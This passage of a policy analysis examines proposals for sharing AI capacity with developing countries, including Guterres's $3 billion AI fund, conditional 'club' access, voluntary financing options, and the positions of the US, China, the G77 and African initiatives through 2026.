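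Developing countries have not demanded unconditional access to technology. The *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI*, which China sponsored in 2024, stresses the importance of technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), made at the Geneva dialogue, the G77 accepted that AI should be safe, accountable and subject to human oversight, and insisted on support so that all countries can put these principles into practice. It also wanted respect for national sovereignty and "policy space". Its dispute with the advocates of a club may therefore be more about who sets the terms and pays for compliance than about whether there should be terms at all.

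States can still agree in name only. At the same dialogue, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, warned that weaker states may have to adopt dominant frameworks that do not suit local conditions, or risk exclusion from data flows, trade and investment. Costa Rica proposed a looser arrangement that would start with shared terms and comparable risk categories and add mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification later. This is Southern support for many of the arrangements a club would need, but not for denying technology to outsiders. Clear endorsements of such denial from Southern governments are hard to find, although most of them joined the nuclear treaty.

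### Access that a supplier can withdraw

A health ministry might build its appointment system around a foreign model that it accesses over the internet. After five years, its clinics might have discarded their old records system and retrained their staff. If the supplier's government then threatened to cut access, the ministry could be worse off than if it had never used the model. Dennis and colleagues warn of this kind of dependence and of its use to force policy changes. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African research institute SAIIA, describes the wider pattern that critics call "tech colonialism", in which the South supplies data and demand while others own the infrastructure and set its rules.

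This danger would remain without the safety condition, because a donor can stop paying for cloud services for budgetary reasons, and a company can leave a market because it loses money. The ministry's protection depends on the form of the help. A model it had downloaded, for example, would keep working after the supplier left.

A club enforces its rules by withdrawing access. If it provided only benefits that it couldn't take back, members could collect them and stop complying. It could make withdrawal less harmful by stopping new chip deliveries while leaving existing public services alone, and by requiring notice and an independent finding first. These protections would make punishment slower and milder, so the club would need better inspections to deter cheating.

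### Open models and rival suppliers

The threat of exclusion may also be weak. Dennis and colleagues observed in early 2025 that most of the world could use freely downloadable models that were nearly as capable as the most advanced ones. Bot Populi notes that the digital industries of China, Brazil, India and Kenya have complicated but not ended American companies' dominance.

In the earlier example, where access is worth 10 and the burden of compliance is 6, outside supply worth more than 4 is enough to keep the state out of the club. For a country with no large data centres or AI developers, the burden might be only 1, so outside supply would have to be worth more than 9. Open models therefore most weaken a club's influence over countries with substantial AI industries, whose compliance matters most for safety. The poorest countries might join anyway, partly because they lack the computers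 to run a large open model.

This is a serious problem for a club that offers only models. A club that controls advanced chips has more leverage, because anyone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it for millions of people.

Developing countries mostly benefit when supply from outside the club improves, because this forces the club to offer better terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, as a very large market for American AI companies, could demand access to advanced systems and the means to develop its own. A small country has no such leverage by itself, which is one reason they want research on regional alliances.

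### Dangerous capabilities and basic capacity

The best argument for conditions is that some AI systems could do great harm. Dennis and colleagues mention intrusive surveillance and biological weapons, and note that once a capability has spread, it may be impossible to recall. Poorer countries could suffer most because they have fewer resources to respond. Dennis and colleagues also worry that help for new developers would intensify competition and lead companies to cut back on safety testing. They conclude that for advanced systems, the harm could outweigh the benefits of sharing.

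This argument is weak against teaching officials, collecting farm data or adapting a small model to a local language, but much stronger against giving a large cluster of advanced chips to any government that asks.

Advocates of conditions also point out, correctly, that free help gives a state no incentive to accept safety rules. But states sometimes fail to comply because they lack the means. A free programme that trained regulators and paid for testing tools would help them comply, which could make a club easier to join.

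The most promising compromise is to share basic capacity freely and attach conditions only to frontier access. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting now with digital infrastructure and narrow applications in areas such as health and farming. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* proposes treating data sets and models as public infrastructure, following the example of India's digital payments system. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, including Okolo, also try to balance access and safety.

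The division leaves open who decides what counts as basic, so the objection about who writes the rules applies here too. The definition has to change as methods improve, and the states that supply the technology have an interest in changing it slowly.

The free part could also be too small to matter. Timcke (2024), of the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, makes a related criticism in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"*. He argues that in its report the advisory body gives too little attention to who owns and controls data centres, treats redistribution as a distant prospect, and makes no concerted effort to direct investment to the Global South. He borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's idea that some sacrifices are too small for the rich to reasonably refuse and others too large for the poor to reasonably demand. The $3 billion that Guterres requested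 is surely near the small end. Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that by 2027 a leading developer may spend $1 billion on compute for one training run, so the whole fund would pay for about three.

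## Who would pay, and what states have done so far

Even a small fund needs donors, and under the UN plan the recipients' governments would owe the donors nothing in return. A club can tell a finance ministry that its money will buy a safety commitment, but the fund's supporters have to give governments and companies some other reason to pay.

### What donors would get

Guterres argues that donors would gain too. In the 2025 United Nations report on financing, he calls AI capacity-building "an investment in shared prosperity" and says that neglected regions would become new markets. He also expects countries that share data, models and compute to agree more easily on how to govern AI.

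In New Delhi in February 2026, he addressed the argument to companies. UN Geneva quotes him as saying that $3 billion was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, and a small price for spreading AI in a way that also benefits the businesses building it. In July he told the Global Dialogue in Geneva that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached $500 billion the year before, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. The $3 billion fund would equal about 0.6% of that investment.

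These comparisons show that the industry could afford the fund, but not that any one company would gain by paying into it. If each dollar in the fund eventually earned AI companies three dollars in extra profit, a $100 million contribution would add $300 million to the industry's profits. A contributor with 20% of the market would receive only $60 million of that, so it would lose $40 million. Any company with less than a third of the market would do better to let the others pay, even though the companies together would triple their money if they all paid.

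A company can partly avoid this problem by donating its own cloud credits or models, since the officials who learn to use them may become its customers. Companies therefore have much more commercial reason to give this kind of help, which is the most likely to tie a country to one supplier, than to give cash that the country could spend on local data or staff.

Foreign ministries and foundations have other reasons to give, such as diplomatic goodwill or a commitment to development, and they don't need to recover the money. But Guterres admits that their budgets are under growing pressure, which is why he looked for less conventional sources.

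### The voluntary sources of money

Grants from governments and philanthropies would still be the fund's main source of money. The most ambitious addition would have a consortium of large platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". Guterres expects that customers and shareholders would hardly notice such a small share.

Raising $3 billion at a rate of 0.01% would take $30 trillion of transactions, roughly what the US economy produces in a year. At 0.05%, it would take $6 trillion.

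Whether this is realistic depends on what counts as a transaction, which Guterres does not define. If it means only a company's own sales, a company with annual sales of $400 billion would contribute $40 million a year at the lower rate and $200 million at the higher one. Raising $3 billion over four years would then take about four companies of that size at the higher rate, or 19 at the lower. If it also covers every payment that passes through a platform, the rate would apply to a much larger sum, but platforms keep only a small part of those payments, so the contribution would take a larger share of their revenue.

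Guterres's main precedent is the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, an international health agency. He says it has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006. That averages about $130 million a year, and at that pace a $3 billion fund would take almost 23 years to fill. More importantly, governments such as France impose the ticket charge by law, so an airline can't opt out and undercut its rivals. The universal service funds he also mentions, which pay for telephone and internet connections in poorly served areas, generally rely on compulsory levies too. Donations are voluntary, so companies could stop making them, and the first to do so would save money at once.

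Guterres also suggests small donations from cryptocurrency exchanges and blockchain services, on the grounds that many of them use a lot of computing power. He does not estimate how much the donations would raise. The exchanges' trading volumes rise and fall sharply, so donations would be a poor way to pay salaries at a training centre.

Development banks could add loans to the fund's grants. With $1 billion in grants and $2 billion in loans, the fund could support $3 billion of projects, but the recipients would owe two thirds of the money. Relying on loans conflicts somewhat with Guterres's finding that AI investment in the least prepared countries often returns too little to attract private lenders. Loans from development banks are cheaper, but borrowers still have to repay them.

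Bonds are the best-tested option. In a scheme used by Gavi, the vaccine alliance, donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, as treasury manager, sells investors bonds backed by these pledges. Gavi gets the proceeds immediately, and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. Guterres reports that this nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

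The bonds make money available sooner, but donors still have to supply all of it, with interest. At an interest rate of 4%, raising $3 billion now would require pledges of about $220 million a year for 20 years, or $4.4 billion in total. Guterres thinks bonds would especially suit data centres, which cost a lot at the start. But chips become outdated within a few years, whereas a vaccine can protect a child for decades. Donors might still be paying in year 15 for hardware that the recipient had replaced in year 5. AI bonds would make more sense for buildings, power supplies or training engineers, because the benefits last longer.

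### From a request to a target

States have never promised this money. In the Global Digital Compact, they asked Guterres only to submit "innovative voluntary financing options" for the General Assembly to consider, and they stressed investment from the private sector and philanthropy. States could meet this commitment in full without contributing any money, and the United Nations page that tracks the compact marks it as completed because Guterres submitted his report.

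In December 2025, the General Assembly reviewed 20 years of work since the World Summit on the Information Society. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), the G77 group of developing countries wanted stronger commitments on AI capacity-building and technology transfer, while the EU and others wanted to keep the text neutral between technologies and consistent with the compact. The outcome mostly followed the approach of the EU and its allies. States also invited the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, to set up an internal task force on financing digital development, which is to report in 2027, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*.

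Guterres himself then set a $3 billion target for the fund in New Delhi. In Geneva on 6 July 2026, he said he would "shortly submit" recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly, and he asked states to back the fund. He named no donors or pledges in the speech. Eleven days later in Shanghai, he again said the recommendations would come soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

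The fund was still a proposal nearly two years after the advisory body recommended it. It is unclear whether the General Assembly has taken it up since, or whether any government has pledged money to it. The South Centre, a research and policy organisation of developing countries, asked for multilateral commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" in its statement at the Geneva dialogue, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

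The capacity network has progressed further, since more than 20 states have nominated centres for it. But a government can nominate an existing university department at almost no cost, and nomination doesn't commit it to train foreigners or share its computers. In Geneva, Guterres still described the network's work in the future tense. It is also unclear whether the centres now operate together and how many people from other countries they have trained.

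Both projects are about to lose their main advocate. Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that a new Secretary-General cannot abolish the Global Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but could give it less priority. The fund would be even easier to neglect, because it exists only as a Secretary-General's recommendation.

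### The American and Chinese positions

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but its government looks unlikely to pay. In February 2026 it voted against even the 40-member scientific panel, joined only by Paraguay, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). In September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

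These statements concern control over AI. The fund would not regulate American companies, so the United States could reject global governance and still contribute. But a government that votes against an advisory panel is unlikely to give to a voluntary UN fund, and American companies may hesitate to give to a fund their government dislikes.

The American position would damage a global safety club more than a fund. Other donors could start a fund without the United States, but a club that offers advanced chips could hardly work without the country whose companies design most of them.

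China supports the UN network and is also building its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as reported in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Guterres was in Shanghai and spoke with the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, after the ceremony.

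It is unclear whether this organisation will reserve training, models or compute for its members, or what members must do to stay in good standing. If it reserves benefits for members but sets no rules on AI, it will lack the compliance condition that defines club access. If it shares its benefits with everyone, it will be closer to the UN plan, though with one dominant sponsor. In either case, any technology it provides would add to the outside supply that weakens an American-led club.

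Chatham House judges that the UN's dialogue cannot compete with the Chinese organisation or with Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains. Its assessment does not cover the fund, but the fund would have a similar weakness because the UN can offer only what others have given it, while the United States and China can encourage their own companies to supply a partner.

### The vote of November 2026

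In November the General Assembly's Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports 42. On either count, fewer than half of the participating delegations voted in favour, but abstentions do not count against a draft.

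The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development and supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. According to РАПСИ, it also stressed technology transfer, digital sovereignty, linguistic diversity and the need to close the digital divide. Neither account of the vote mentions a decision to create the fund or contribute to it. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

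Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the split arose because some states did not want the text to prioritise help for developing countries or express concern about the concentration of technology in a few companies and states. The opponents mostly gave other reasons. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive talks had taken place. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

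Governments can use procedural objections to hide substantive ones, and the G77's experience in December 2025 suggests that rich countries do resist stronger language on technology transfer. But Russia's sponsorship gave many European governments a reason to be wary whatever the text said, so the vote is weak evidence of how they would respond to a request for money. Still, the EU's members, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and Norway voted no, and they are among the donors the fund would most need.

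EconoTimes reports that Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed resources for participating meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue, planned for New York in 2027. Helping delegations prepare for and attend a conference would cost a tiny fraction of $3 billion, so if states have not secured even that, the fund's prospects are poor.

### African alternatives

Regional funds might raise money sooner, since a government or bank can support its neighbours without waiting for 193 states to agree. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme aim to mobilise up to $10 billion through their AI 10 Billion Initiative. Divided evenly among Africa's 54 countries, this would be about $185 million each, several times what the UN fund could offer.

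But the $10 billion is a target, and it is unclear how much of it anyone has committed. Development banks mainly lend, and "mobilising" money usually includes attracting private investment, so much of the total would probably have to be repaid or earn a profit. Comparing it with a fund that gives grants therefore makes the African initiative look more generous than it is.

In 2025 the Global AI Summit on Africa had already set a larger target, resolving to establish a $60 billion fund. Guterres warned in his financing report that many such announcements were preliminary and that several lacked a clearly identified source of money. He therefore proposed a platform where donors could compare their plans and avoid paying twice for the same thing. The platform would be useful even if states never created the UN fund.

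Even with a fully financed African fund, Haiti and Nepal would need a global fund or funds for their own regions. Guterres counted 48 vulnerable states outside Africa that the recent announcements would not necessarily cover.
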